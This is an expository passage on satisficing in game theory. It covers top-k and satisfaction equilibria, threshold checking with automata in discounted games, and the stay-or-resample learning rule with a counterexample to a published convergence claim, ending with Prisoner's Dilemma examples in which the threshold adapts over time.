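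The result depends on letting the game determine who takes the second-best action. If a designer names that player in advance, the mean number of equilibria is only 2, and about 86% of games have an equilibrium, however many players there are. The theorem is also informative only when there are many players. With two actions each, the error term in its proof is far above 1 for ten players, so it guarantees nothing, but the error falls to about 0.1% for thirty. In two-action games, a player who accepts its second-best action accepts anything, so the theorem is about whether there is a profile in which everyone except possibly one player is best responding.

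Real games have structure that randomly drawn games lack, and it can make an equilibrium more or less likely to exist. In an ordinal potential game, a single ranking of all profiles agrees with each player's own preferences whenever only that player changes its action. A profile at the top of this common ranking is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush relax this condition by letting each player rank an action up to k − 1 places lower than the common ranking does. At the top profile, every player's action ranks first in the common ranking, so it is among that player's own top k choices, and the profile is a top-k equilibrium.

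Their example is an industry in which firms choose production processes and prefer those whose inputs are less congested. If that is all they care about, the game is a potential game. If each firm also prefers to share a process with one particular competitor when congestion is equal, a pure Nash equilibrium may no longer exist, but an equilibrium with k = 2 always exists.

Opposed interests have the reverse effect, at least for the related standard of epsilon-equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, found that when payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, a game with enough players almost certainly has a pure epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon above 0. Each player's chance of being satisfied at a given profile rises only slightly, but these increases multiply across players, so the expected number of equilibria grows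 without limit. In games where the players' payoffs always sum to zero and each player has sufficiently many actions, the probability instead falls to 0 for any epsilon below half the range of the random draws used to build the payoffs. In matching pennies, where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, no pure profile qualifies until epsilon reaches 2, and then all of them do.

### How much the concept rules out

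If an equilibrium concept accepts nearly every profile, an equilibrium will usually exist, but the concept predicts very little. Pradelski and Tarbush therefore measure a concept's precision, the share of all profiles it rules out. Precision is low in the worst case. In some games with ten actions per player and k = 9, 90% of profiles are equilibria.

In random games with many players, precision is high. In a game with thirty players and ten actions each, a player avoids its worst reply with probability 9/10, so on average all thirty avoid it in 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of profiles. They prove that for any fixed level below 100%, all but an exponentially small fraction of games have at least that precision, even when players only need to avoid their worst reply (k = m − 1).

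Equilibria can make up a tiny share of all profiles and still be very numerous. Thirty players with ten actions each have 10³⁰ profiles. With k = 2, there are on average 2³⁰ equilibria, or about a billion, compared with one pure Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush call the two concepts equally precise for large games in the sense that both numbers are negligible fractions of the total. But having a billion candidates makes it much harder to predict what the thirty players will do, and Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that they have no theory of which equilibrium will occur.

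### Reaching a top-k equilibrium

The top-k response dynamic is a simple process by which players might arrive at one. In each period, every player has a fixed chance, above 0 and below 1, of becoming active. An active player picks at random from its top k replies to the others' current actions, each with positive probability. But if nobody's action has changed since the player was last active, it keeps its current action.

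Pradelski and Tarbush prove that this process almost surely stops at a top-k equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of games. The theorem requires that every player has k of at least 2 and that the number of actions per player stays within a fixed limit as the number of players grows. It could not hold with k = 1 for everyone, because more than a third of large random games have no pure Nash equilibrium for the process to stop at.

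The proof uses a result from *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) that nearly all games with a pure Nash equilibrium are connected, meaning that each pure Nash equilibrium can be reached by some sequence of best responses from any profile that is not a pure Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush take a game with a k = 2 equilibrium and alter the rankings at that profile, demoting the best reply of each player who is using its second-best. The profile is now a pure Nash equilibrium of the altered game, so a path of best responses almost always leads there. Every step on that path is also a top-2 reply in the original game, so the dynamic takes it with positive probability. The players eventually follow such a path to the equilibrium, and the exception for unchanged play lets them stay there.

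A satisfied player can still move under this process, because it picks again among its top k replies whenever something has changed, whereas a player on a satisficing path stays put once it is best responding. The process also requires more information than a one-bit signal of success, because a player must observe the others' actions and be able to compare its own replies to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 2, play can settle on any of the four profiles, including those in which one player defects while the other cooperates.

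The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. Computing an equilibrium directly can also be hard. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the weakest version of the standard, in which each player need only avoid an action that is strictly worse than all its others. For games with a compact description, deciding whether such a profile exists is NP-complete, as it is for pure Nash equilibrium, for any fixed number of actions from two upwards.

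The proof turns a logic formula into a game. Each variable in the formula becomes a group of m players. If the groups' actions encode a solution to the formula, everyone gets a large bonus, which disappears if any single player changes action. Otherwise, the players in each group get payoffs from 0 to m − 1 in some order, and the player who gets 0 would do better with any other action. So a profile in which no player is playing a worst reply exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

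Potential games always have such a profile, but finding one is PLS-complete. This makes it one of the hardest local-search problems, which no known algorithm solves in polynomial time. However, in one class of network games, where each player interacts only with its neighbours, Ahunbay and colleagues found that a profile without worst replies always exists and is easy to find, while deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists remains hard.

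Satisfying only some of the players is generally easier. If players have ten actions each, a randomised algorithm can quickly find a profile in which 90% of them avoid their worst reply. This is plausible because a player choosing at random avoids it nine times in ten. But finding a profile in which more than 10% of players best respond is NP-hard. These results describe the worst cases among compact games, so they are consistent with a process that works in most random games.

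### What tolerance does in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Rank and epsilon both measure how an action compares with the player's alternatives, whereas a payoff threshold does not depend on them. The two approaches favour different outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each profile, the table gives the lowest epsilon and the lowest common k at which it is stable, and the highest common payoff threshold at which both players are satisfied.

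| Profile | Payoffs | Lowest epsilon | Lowest k | Highest common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 5, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Any epsilon that allows mutual cooperation also allows exploitation, whereas a shared threshold of 3 allows only mutual cooperation. So making two agents more tolerant of small losses is not the same as making them satisfied with a payoff of 3.

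### Thresholds in games that go on forever

Tolerance and thresholds become more similar in games with many rounds, where a maximiser may upset a good arrangement for a tiny gain. Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, study players who collect rewards in every round of an endless game. A player's total is the sum of these rewards, with a reward received after j rounds divided by dʲ, where d is a discount factor above 1.

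In their two-player example, with d = 2 and numbers added for illustration, the first player has two options in round 0. It can take 10, after which neither player receives anything more, or hand control to the second player, who then chooses in each round whether to stay or leave. Staying gives the second player 1 and lets it choose again. Leaving gives the first player 1,000 and ends all further rewards.

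If the second player leaves after four rounds, it collects ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 = 0.9375, and the first player gets 1,000/32 = 31.25, which is better than 10. But a maximiser in the second player's position will not leave then, because a fifth round is worth another 1/32, a sixth another 1/64, and so on. It stays forever, and its total approaches 1, which is 0.0625 more than it would get by leaving after four rounds. The first player would then get nothing, so it anticipates this and takes the 10 at the start, leaving the second player with 0 instead of 0.9375.

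Suppose instead that the second player is satisfied with any total of at least 0.9. It can then leave after four rounds with no reason to regret it. Both players do better than under maximisation.

The threshold makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because the second player is also satisfied if it stays forever. Rajasekaran and colleagues in effect apply the generalised satisfaction equilibrium to strategies for a whole game, so an equilibrium may leave players dissatisfied if they cannot reach their thresholds by changing their own strategies. If the first player needs 20, there is an equilibrium in which it hands over control, the second player stays forever and the first player gets 0. Taking the 10 would also leave the first player short of 20, so 0 and 10 count as equally bad.

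### Checking a threshold with a finite memory

*On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) studies endless games in which one player tries to keep a discounted total cost down and the other tries to push it up. It shows how a computer can check whether one player can guarantee a total on the right side of a threshold whatever the other does, even though the game has infinitely many possible reward sequences. A robot that must finish within its battery life faces this kind of problem, because it needs a plan that stays within the limit but not necessarily the one that uses the least power.

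The method tracks how much reward the player still needs. If the total must reach g and the current reward is a, then the rewards from the next round onwards must add up to d(g − a), measured from that round. For example, with d = 2, a player who needs 3 and receives 1 now needs 4. If every reward is between −5 and 5, all future rewards together are worth between −10 and 10. A need above 10 cannot be met, and a need of −10 or below is certain to be met. With whole-number rewards and a whole-number threshold, only the whole numbers in between need tracking, so a machine with finitely many states, called a comparator automaton, can track them. Fractional thresholds require more states, but the same method works.

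This also shows why d has to be an integer. With d = 1.5, a need of 3 can become 4.5 and then 6.75, and suitable rewards can keep the need within bounds while its decimal expansion grows longer, so the list of values to remember may never end. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, note that finite automata exist for all rational thresholds only when d is an integer, and that it is an open question which individual thresholds work for other values of d.

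The restriction is severe for patient agents because the smallest permitted d is 2. Each round then counts half as much as the one before, and a reward ten rounds away counts for less than a thousandth as much as one now. A designer who wants the next round to count 99% as much as this one needs d to be about 1.01. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) handles factors between 1 and 2 by approximating the total from below. Any strategy that passes its test for a minimum total does reach that total, but the test can miss strategies that exceed the minimum only narrowly.

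When d is an integer, the gain in speed can be large. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi combine the game with the automaton, which reduces the problem to whether a player can force the game to reach, or to avoid, certain marked states. The time needed to solve this grows linearly with the number of states and moves in the game. Value iteration, the standard method for finding the optimum, updates the value of every state on each pass, and the number of passes needed also grows with the number of states.

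Bansal and colleagues compared value iteration with the automaton method on about 290 games with d = 2 and costs of at most 5. Value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton method solved games with more than 50,000. Seeking a threshold instead of the optimum did not bring this benefit by itself. When they stopped value iteration as soon as it showed whether the threshold could be met, it still took as long as full optimisation in the worst case, and it slowed sharply for thresholds near the optimum. The small costs in the test favoured the automaton method, because the automaton's size grows in proportion to the largest cost, which affects value iteration much less.

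A designer can also combine the automaton with a condition on the order of events, such as always returning to a charging station, and look for a strategy that meets both. Earlier work showed that this is not possible in general for optimal strategies.

### From two players to many

When a game has more than two players and their aims are not directly opposed, the task is to find an equilibrium, not just a guarantee for one side. Rajasekaran and colleagues fix a set of players to be satisfied, then look for an endless course of play that satisfies exactly those players and never gives a dissatisfied player the chance to reach its threshold by deviating. To test the second condition for a dissatisfied player j, they treat all the other players as a single opponent whose only aim is to stop j. They delete every situation from which j could reach its threshold despite that opponent, and search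 for the course of play in what remains.

Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is in PSPACE, so a computer can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the game, though the time may still grow exponentially. This bound assumes that the size of the input grows in proportion to the rewards themselves, not their number of digits. The computer can also find an equilibrium that satisfies as many players as possible by testing every possible set of satisfied players in turn, reusing the same memory. An earlier general method would give only a weaker bound, NEXPTIME, which allows exponential time on a machine that can guess correctly. Rajasekaran and colleagues conjecture that the problem is also PSPACE-hard but did not prove it.

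### Several thresholds and the link to epsilon

A player with a single threshold of 20 is indifferent between totals of 10 and 0, which is often not what its designer wants. Rajasekaran and colleagues also allow a list of thresholds, and each player tries to meet as many as it can. A player with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 prefers a total of 11 to a total of 9, but is indifferent between 11 and 14. Strictly, such a player is a maximiser whose utility rises in steps. With multiple thresholds, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is still in PSPACE.

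If each threshold has its own automaton, the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. Bertrand and colleagues instead use a single automaton whose size grows only linearly. This works because the distance between two needs is multiplied by d in every round, so all but one soon become either impossible to meet or certain to be met. With d = 2 and rewards of up to 10 in size, a need stays open only between −20 and 20. The needs for two thresholds 5 apart are 80 apart after four rounds, so at most one can still be open. Bertrand and colleagues apply this method to a single agent facing chance events, where it lets a computer maximise the expected value of a stepped utility exactly.

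Closely spaced thresholds also connect this kind of satisficing to epsilon-equilibrium. Suppose that every player's thresholds cover the whole range of totals it could get, with gaps of at most epsilon, and that reaching a threshold exactly counts as meeting it. A player who could gain epsilon or more by deviating would then meet at least one more threshold. No player can do that in an equilibrium of the stepped game, so any such equilibrium is also an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game. Rajasekaran and colleagues define epsilon-equilibrium slightly more strictly than Pradelski and Tarbush do, because they count a gain of exactly epsilon as a reason to deviate. Under the stricter definition, exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an epsilon-equilibrium only if epsilon is greater than 1.

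The link runs in only one direction, as the example with the patient second player shows. If that player has thresholds at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, leaving after four rounds meets four of them, and staying forever, for a total of 1, meets the same four, so the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium. If the thresholds are instead 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, staying forever meets the last one, but leaving never does, however long the player waits. The second player therefore stays, the first player takes the 10, and the cooperative outcome is lost, even though the second player could gain at most 0.0625 by deviating from it, well below the 0.25 gap between thresholds. Rajasekaran and colleagues leave open whether some choice of thresholds can always recover an epsilon-equilibrium. If so, their algorithm could find epsilon-equilibria in a very general class of games.

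## Learning with a fixed threshold

Agents that know neither the game nor one another's thresholds can still look for a satisfaction equilibrium by trial and error. Ross and Chaib-draa proposed the simplest way to do it, the stay-or-resample rule, and Perlaza and colleagues later adopted it. Each agent does the following:

1. In the first round, draw an action at random and play it.
2. Find out whether the action was satisfying.
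3. If it was, play it again in the next round. If not, draw a new action at random, with some chance of drawing each one.
4. Go back to step 2.

The agent needs one bit of feedback per round, "satisfied" or "not satisfied". It doesn't need to know how large its payoff was, what the other players did, or even that there are other players. In a radio network, the receiver can send this bit to its transmitter after each round.

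A satisfied agent may still have to move later, because another agent's move can push its payoff below the threshold. Play settles only when everyone is satisfied in the same round.

The new action has to be random. If the two friends choosing between cafés each switched whenever they failed to meet, they would keep swapping places and never meet. If each tosses a coin instead, they meet with probability ½ each day, so they need two more days on average.

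Ross and Chaib-draa suggested two ways of drawing the new action. An agent can give all its actions equal probability, or it can make each action's probability inversely proportional to how often it has played that action. Under the second rule, an action played once is four times as likely to be drawn as one played four times. Their experiments generally produced Pareto-optimal results, but this does not hold for every threshold, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

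### The Prisoner's Dilemma, round by round

Suppose that both players have a threshold of 3 and that an unsatisfied player draws "cooperate" or "defect" with equal probability. The next round depends only on the current one:

- After mutual cooperation, both players are satisfied and play has settled.
- After one-sided defection, the defector has 5 and stays. The cooperator has 0 and draws again. Half the time it cooperates again and nothing changes, and half the time it defects, which leads to mutual defection.
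- After mutual defection, both players draw again. The result is mutual cooperation with probability ¼, one-sided defection with probability ½ and mutual defection with probability ¼.

Let x be the average number of further rounds needed to reach mutual cooperation from mutual defection, and y the number needed from one-sided defection. Then

y = 1 + ½y + ½x
x = 1 + ½y + ¼x.

Substituting y = x + 2 from the first equation into the second gives x = 8 and y = 10. If the first round is random, each of the four profiles has probability ¼, so the average is (0 + 10 + 10 + 8)/4 = 7 further rounds.

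One-sided defection is the slowest start because the defector won't change its action until the other player defects too. If both players drew actions again whenever either was unsatisfied, they would need only 3 further rounds on average.

With a threshold of 1, mutual defection also satisfies both players. If only one player defects, the cooperator keeps drawing actions until it draws defection, and both players then keep defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore survives only if the players start with it, and three runs in four end in mutual defection.

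With a threshold of 4, no profile satisfies both players, so play never settles. In the long run, exactly one player defects in half of all rounds, both defect in three-eighths, and both cooperate in one-eighth.

| Threshold | Where play ends | Average further rounds | Average long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < t ≤ 1 | mutual defection (¾) or mutual cooperation (¼) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 < t ≤ 3 | mutual cooperation | 7 | 3 |
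| 3 < t ≤ 5 | never settles | – | 2 |
| t > 5 | never settles | – | 2.25 |

The low threshold gives the fastest convergence and the lowest average payoff. Players who can never both be satisfied do better on average than players who are satisfied with a payoff of 1, because their constant searching breaks up mutual defection. The higher average does not help an agent that needs a payoff of at least 4, since it reaches that level in only a quarter of rounds.

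### A convergence theorem and a counterexample

Perlaza and colleagues stated in 2011, as their Proposition 10, that the stay-or-resample rule reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time if every action has a positive probability in every draw and three hypotheses hold:

1. The game has at least one satisfaction equilibrium.
2. Every player always has a satisfying action, whatever the others do.
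3. The numbers of players and actions are finite.

Their proof uses the fact that one of the action profiles is an equilibrium. Since every action has a positive probability, the players will eventually play that profile, and then nobody changes action again.

The claim about profiles is the weak step. Only unsatisfied players draw actions, so a profile may be unreachable even though each action in it has a positive probability whenever its player draws. This happens in the following game with two players and three actions each. Player 1 is satisfied when playing action 1 against action 1, action 2 against action 2, or any action against action 3. Player 2 is satisfied when playing action 2 against action 1, action 1 against action 2, or any action against action 3. The table lists who is satisfied at each profile.

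| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | player 1 | player 2 | player 1 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | player 2 | player 1 | player 1 |
| Player 1 plays 3 | player 2 | player 2 | both |

All three hypotheses hold. The profile (3, 3) satisfies both players, each player has a satisfying action against each of the other's three actions, and the game is finite. No other profile satisfies both players, so (3, 3) is the only equilibrium.

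Now suppose that play starts somewhere else. The players could reach (3, 3) in two ways:

- One player is already playing 3 and the other switches to 3. But any action is satisfying against 3, so the other player is satisfied and stays where it is.
- Both players switch to 3 in the same round. But both would have to be unsatisfied, and at every profile at least one of them is satisfied.

The players therefore reach the equilibrium only if they start there, which has probability 1/9 when the first draw is uniform. Otherwise they search forever. Changing the exploration probabilities does not help, because the player who would have to switch actions never draws a new one.

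Five years before Perlaza and colleagues published their proposition, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) used the same game, with payoffs of 1 and 0, to prove a more general result in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*. The result concerns "uncoupled" rules, in which a player's behaviour may depend on its own payoff function but not on anyone else's. No such rule can guarantee convergence to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one if each player applies the same rule in every round and remembers only the last round, even if the players can see one another's actions. When everyone always has a satisfying action, the satisfaction equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the 0-or-1 game, so the result applies to the stay-or-resample rule with fixed exploration probabilities.

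Nobody appears to have published a correction to Proposition 10. White and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they called the published statements about convergence "somewhat unclear" and reported simulations in which the rule failed to reach an equilibrium, but they did not give a counterexample. In their 2010 paper, Perlaza and colleagues had made a similar claim for a related rule, which also shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. They said the rule converges with probability 1 if no player has an action that satisfies that player whatever the others do. No player in the three-action game has such an action, so the game refutes that claim too.

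### What the theorem needs

In *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024) study sequences of action profiles in which the only players who change their actions are unsatisfied ones, who may switch to any action. They call a player satisfied when that player is playing a best response. They show that a certain random process of this kind converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in exactly those games where such a sequence leads from every profile to an equilibrium.

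The same reasoning works for thresholds. Suppose that every profile has a path to an equilibrium and that no exploration probability ever falls below some fixed positive number. Then, for some number L, the players have at least a fixed positive chance p of reaching an equilibrium within L rounds from any profile. The chance that they are still searching after m blocks of L rounds is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to 0 as m grows. If some profile has no path to an equilibrium, players who start there never settle.

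The Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 3 has the necessary paths, because one-sided defection can lead to mutual defection and then to mutual cooperation. But it violates the second hypothesis of Proposition 10, since no action satisfies a player whose opponent defects. So that hypothesis is not necessary for convergence, and all three hypotheses together are not sufficient.

The fixed minimum on the exploration probabilities also matters. Proposition 10 requires only that they be positive in each round, which does not guarantee that an agent ever finds a satisfying action. For example, an agent might have two actions, only one of which is satisfying, and start with the unsatisfying one. It picks the satisfying one with probability 1/4 on its first new draw, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. All these probabilities are positive, but the chance that it never picks the satisfying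 action is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2.

With two players, a path is guaranteed if some equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player's action there is the only one that satisfies that player against the other's action. This condition is easy to check. From any other profile, an unsatisfied player can switch to its equilibrium action while the other player keeps its action. If the other player is not yet playing its equilibrium action, it is now unsatisfied and can switch too. In the three-action game, (3, 3) is not strict, because every action satisfies a player who faces a 3.

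The condition does not extend to three players. Hart and Mas-Colell give a three-player game in which each player always has exactly one best reply and the only pure equilibrium is for all three to play their third action. Otherwise, the players are arranged in a circle and each tries to avoid matching the one before it. From certain starting profiles, only one player at a time has a reason to move and at most one is ever playing the third action, so play never reaches the equilibrium.

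### Clipping actions

Perlaza and colleagues described one obstacle to convergence, which they called a clipping action: an action that satisfies its player whatever the others do. Under the stay-or-resample rule, a player that draws one never changes its action again. If another player then has no way to be satisfied, the search never ends.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose that Row needs a payoff of 1 and Column needs 3, so that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Defecting is a clipping action for Row because it always gives Row at least 1, but Column cannot get more than 1 against a defector. If Row starts by defecting, it never switches, and Column never gets the 3 it needs. If Row starts by cooperating and Column by defecting, Row gets 0 and draws until it defects, which leads to the same result. Only the one in four runs that begin with mutual cooperation settle.

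Such cases do not contradict Proposition 10, because a player with no satisfying action violates its second hypothesis. The three-action game is a more serious problem for the theorem because it meets all the hypotheses.

To see how often blocking happens, Perlaza and colleagues ran the rule on the simulated radio channel they had used to compare equilibria. Full power is a clipping action for transmitter 2 there, and it leaves transmitter 1 unable to reach its required rate. They counted a run as blocked if one transmitter kept the same power for 100 rounds in a row while the other was still changing. About 30% of runs were blocked. Full power is one of 32 levels, so a single draw selects it only 3% of the time. The rest of the blocking must come from repeated draws, and probably also from other high power levels that have the same effect.

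Of the runs that converged, 80% did so in fewer than 20 updates, which is 56% of all runs (0.7 × 0.8). Favouring less-used power levels did not significantly change the speed, and blocking was common either way. All of these runs used the same channel conditions, so the 30% failure rate is not an estimate for radio networks in general.

A clipping action is harmless if the others can still be satisfied. When both transmitters in the radio game reach their rates at full power, full power is a clipping action for each of them, because a transmitter that succeeds against the strongest interference also succeeds against anything weaker. Perlaza and colleagues wrote that the game has no clipping actions in this case, which contradicts their own definition. These clipping actions guarantee convergence, since an unsatisfied transmitter can always draw full power and then never has to move again.

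A designer could prevent blocking by removing the power levels that cause it from transmitter 2's list. But the designer would have to know the channel and both transmitters' needs, and the rule was meant to work without a central planner who knows these things.

### How the search grows with the number of agents

Even when the rule is certain to converge, it may take far too long. Suppose that 20 agents each control one two-position switch on a machine that runs only when every switch is in the right position, and that each agent is satisfied only when the machine runs. Until then, every agent draws again in every round, so each round tests one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 profiles at random. The search takes about a million rounds on average, or about a billion with 30 agents.

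The feedback helps the agents so little because its one bit depends on all of them at once. An agent whose switch is right gets the same signal as an agent whose switch is wrong, and both draw again. If each switch had a light showing whether it was in the right position, each agent could stop as soon as its light came on, and all 20 would finish in about 6 rounds on average.

Many games fall between these two cases. For instance, if each of the 20 agents has at least one clipping action, an agent needs on average no more than one new draw after the first round to find one. At least one agent draws in every round before play settles, so the search lasts at most 20 further rounds on average. The number of possible profiles is therefore a poor guide to how long the search takes, unless the agents can only be satisfied all at once.

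White and colleagues tested the rule on agents competing for limited resources. Each agent chose one of ten resources and was satisfied if it received the amount it needed. With uniform draws, the rule reached an equilibrium in 16.5% of runs with 20 agents and 36% with 30 agents. The version that favours less-used actions reached one less often, in 9.5% and 12% of runs respectively.

Satisfying everyone was usually impossible in these tests, so the figures do not measure how well the rule finds satisfaction equilibria. On average, the 20 agents needed about 71 units and the resources held about 59, while the 30 agents needed 105 units and the resources held 40. Most of the equilibria must therefore have been generalised satisfaction equilibria with some agents unsatisfied. The stay-or-resample rule cannot stop at such an equilibrium, because an unsatisfied agent keeps drawing even when no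 action would help. The rule did better on the share of agents satisfied, which was 66% with 20 agents, compared with about 75% for the best alternatives tested.

An agent with more information could draw only from the actions that would satisfy it against the others' current actions. *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks* describes such a process, called the satisfaction response, which converges in certain classes of games. It fails to converge in the three-action game. Starting from (1, 1), the players take turns switching actions, moving to (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to (1, 1).

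### Noisy payoffs

So far we have assumed that an agent always knows whether its payoff met the threshold. Real measurements are noisy, so a satisfied agent will abandon an action that was working after one bad reading.

Noise makes the choice of threshold matter more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, thresholds of 2 and 3 have the same satisfaction equilibrium, mutual cooperation, and without noise the rule behaves identically under both. But mutual cooperation gives each player exactly 3, so if a small random error makes each reading too high or too low with equal probability, players with a threshold of 3 will think they have fallen short in half of the rounds in which they both cooperate. They keep abandoning cooperation and take about ten rounds to return to it, so in the long run they cooperate in only 19% of rounds. Players with a threshold of 2 never make this mistake if the errors are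 smaller than 1, and their cooperation lasts.

Larger errors can mislead the players at any threshold. Suppose each player's bit is wrong with probability 1% in every round, independently of everything else. The players leave mutual cooperation about once in 100 rounds and take about 10 rounds to return, so they spend 91% of their time there. If the bit is wrong 10% of the time, they spend only 49% of their time cooperating.

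The players can reduce the error by reacting more slowly. If both hold each action for five rounds and then go by the majority of their five readings, an error rate of 10% falls to just under 1%. The search then takes five times as many rounds, and an agent with an unsatisfying action keeps it for longer. More readings would reduce the error further, but no finite number eliminates it, so play never settles permanently.

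### Letting satisfied agents explore

Blocking and the failure in the three-action game both happen because a satisfied agent never changes its action. One remedy is to let satisfied agents experiment occasionally. The agents can then reach every profile, but they also keep experimenting once they are at an equilibrium.

In the three-action game, suppose a satisfied player draws a new action with probability δ in each round. The players reach (3, 3) from any other profile only if the unsatisfied player draws 3, with probability ⅓, and the satisfied player experiments and also draws 3, with probability δ/3. The chance per round is therefore δ/9. Once at (3, 3), each player leaves it with probability 2δ/3, so for small δ the chance that at least one leaves is about 4δ/3, or 12 times the chance of arriving. The players therefore spend about one round in 13 at the equilibrium, which is less than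 the one in nine they would spend there if they chose at random in every round.

Experimenting less often does not help, because it lengthens the time players take to reach the equilibrium and the time they stay there by the same factor. With δ = 1%, the players need 900 rounds on average to find the equilibrium and then stay for about 75. If they all stop experimenting at a time fixed in advance, they have about a one-in-13 chance of being at the equilibrium when they stop.

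White and colleagues had more success with agents that keep a longer record. In regret matching, each agent estimates how much more often another action would have satisfied it in the past, and switches to actions with a high estimate. One version needs only the same one-bit feedback as the stay-or-resample rule, plus a memory of the agent's own past actions and results. It reached an equilibrium in 73% of runs with 20 agents and 52% with 30. Its agents must occasionally act at random ("trembles") to learn about actions they would otherwise neglect. White and colleagues found it best to stop the trembles after a set number of rounds, but they had no general method for choosing that number. A version in which agents also see one another's actions reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs with 20 agents and 76% with 30.

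A little memory is enough to guarantee convergence if the agents can see whether anyone has moved. In a rule by Hart and Mas-Colell, a player keeps its action only if it is best replying and everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds. Otherwise it draws an action at random. Any change therefore makes every player draw again, so every profile can be reached. They proved that this rule converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has one. It is slow because the players have to draw the equilibrium twice in a row by chance. This takes about 100 rounds on average in the three-action game. For the 20 agents with switches, it would take about a trillion rounds instead of a million.

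Perlaza and colleagues suggested more selective exploration, in which a satisfied player moves if it sees that others have been unsatisfied for a long time. In the simplest version, a shared signal shows whether everyone is satisfied, and all players draw again whenever someone is not. The players in the three-action game would then find (3, 3) in nine rounds on average, counting the first, and stay there. The signal would also free a blocked radio channel, because transmitter 2 would give up full power when transmitter 1 was unsatisfied. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result does not apply here, because the signal gives each player some information about the others' payoffs.

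Someone has to collect and broadcast this signal, but Perlaza and colleagues had assumed that the devices could not exchange messages. The players must also be willing to give up a satisfying action to help others, and a player that cares only about its own threshold has no reason to do so. If the game has no satisfaction equilibrium, the signal never shows that everyone is satisfied, so even players who could have stayed satisfied keep searching forever.

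## Learning with a threshold that adapts

A fixed threshold works well only if somebody sets it at the right level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a threshold of 3 leads the players to cooperate, but 1 usually leads them to defect and 4 keeps them searching forever. An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot know that 3 is right. It can start with a guess and adjust it in response to its payoffs, which turns the threshold into an aspiration level.

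The usual correction is a weighted average:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, an agent that aspires to 4 and gets 1 lowers its aspiration to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration moves. Old payoffs lose weight by a factor of λ each round, so the aspiration is a fading average of everything the agent has received, plus a shrinking remnant of its first guess.

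### The Prisoner's Dilemma from a high and a low start

In both runs below, λ is 0.8 and the players follow the stay-or-resample rule, with their current aspirations as thresholds. A player who resamples chooses "cooperate" (C) or "defect" (D) with equal probability. The draws shown are one possible sequence. In the first run, both players start with an aspiration of 4.

| Round | Row, Column | Payoffs | Aspirations | Satisfied |
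|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, D | 1, 1 | 4.00, 4.00 | neither |
| 2 | C, C | 3, 3 | 3.40, 3.40 | neither |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | 3.32, 3.32 | neither |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | 2.86, 2.86 | Row |
| 5 | D, D | 1, 1 | 3.28, 2.28 | neither |
| 6 | C, C | 3, 3 | 2.83, 2.03 | both |

Both players cooperate in round 2 but then stop, because they still aspire to a payoff above 3. By round 6 their aspirations have fallen far enough for them to accept mutual cooperation. From then on they cooperate in every round, and their aspirations rise towards 3.

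In the second run, both start with an aspiration of 0.5.

| Round | Row, Column | Payoffs | Aspirations | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 5, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | Row |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 1.40, 0.40 | Column |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | 1.32, 0.52 | Column |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | 1.06, 1.42 | neither |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | 1.04, 1.33 | both |

Exploiting Column in round 1 raises Row's aspiration to 1.4, so the payoff of 1 from mutual defection no longer satisfies Row. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, both players would have kept defecting from round 2 onwards.

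From the high start, play can never settle on mutual defection, whatever λ is. Mutual defection satisfies both players only if neither aspires to more than 1, so their aspirations must add up to 2 or less. But the two payoffs add up to at least 2 in every profile, so a sum of aspirations that starts above 2 stays above it. One-sided defection cannot last either, because the cooperator gets 0, and its aspiration falls towards 0 without ever reaching it. The players therefore reach mutual cooperation with probability 1. If a lone cooperator got −5 instead of 0, this argument would fail, because one-sided defection would lower the sum of aspirations and the players could come to accept mutual defection.

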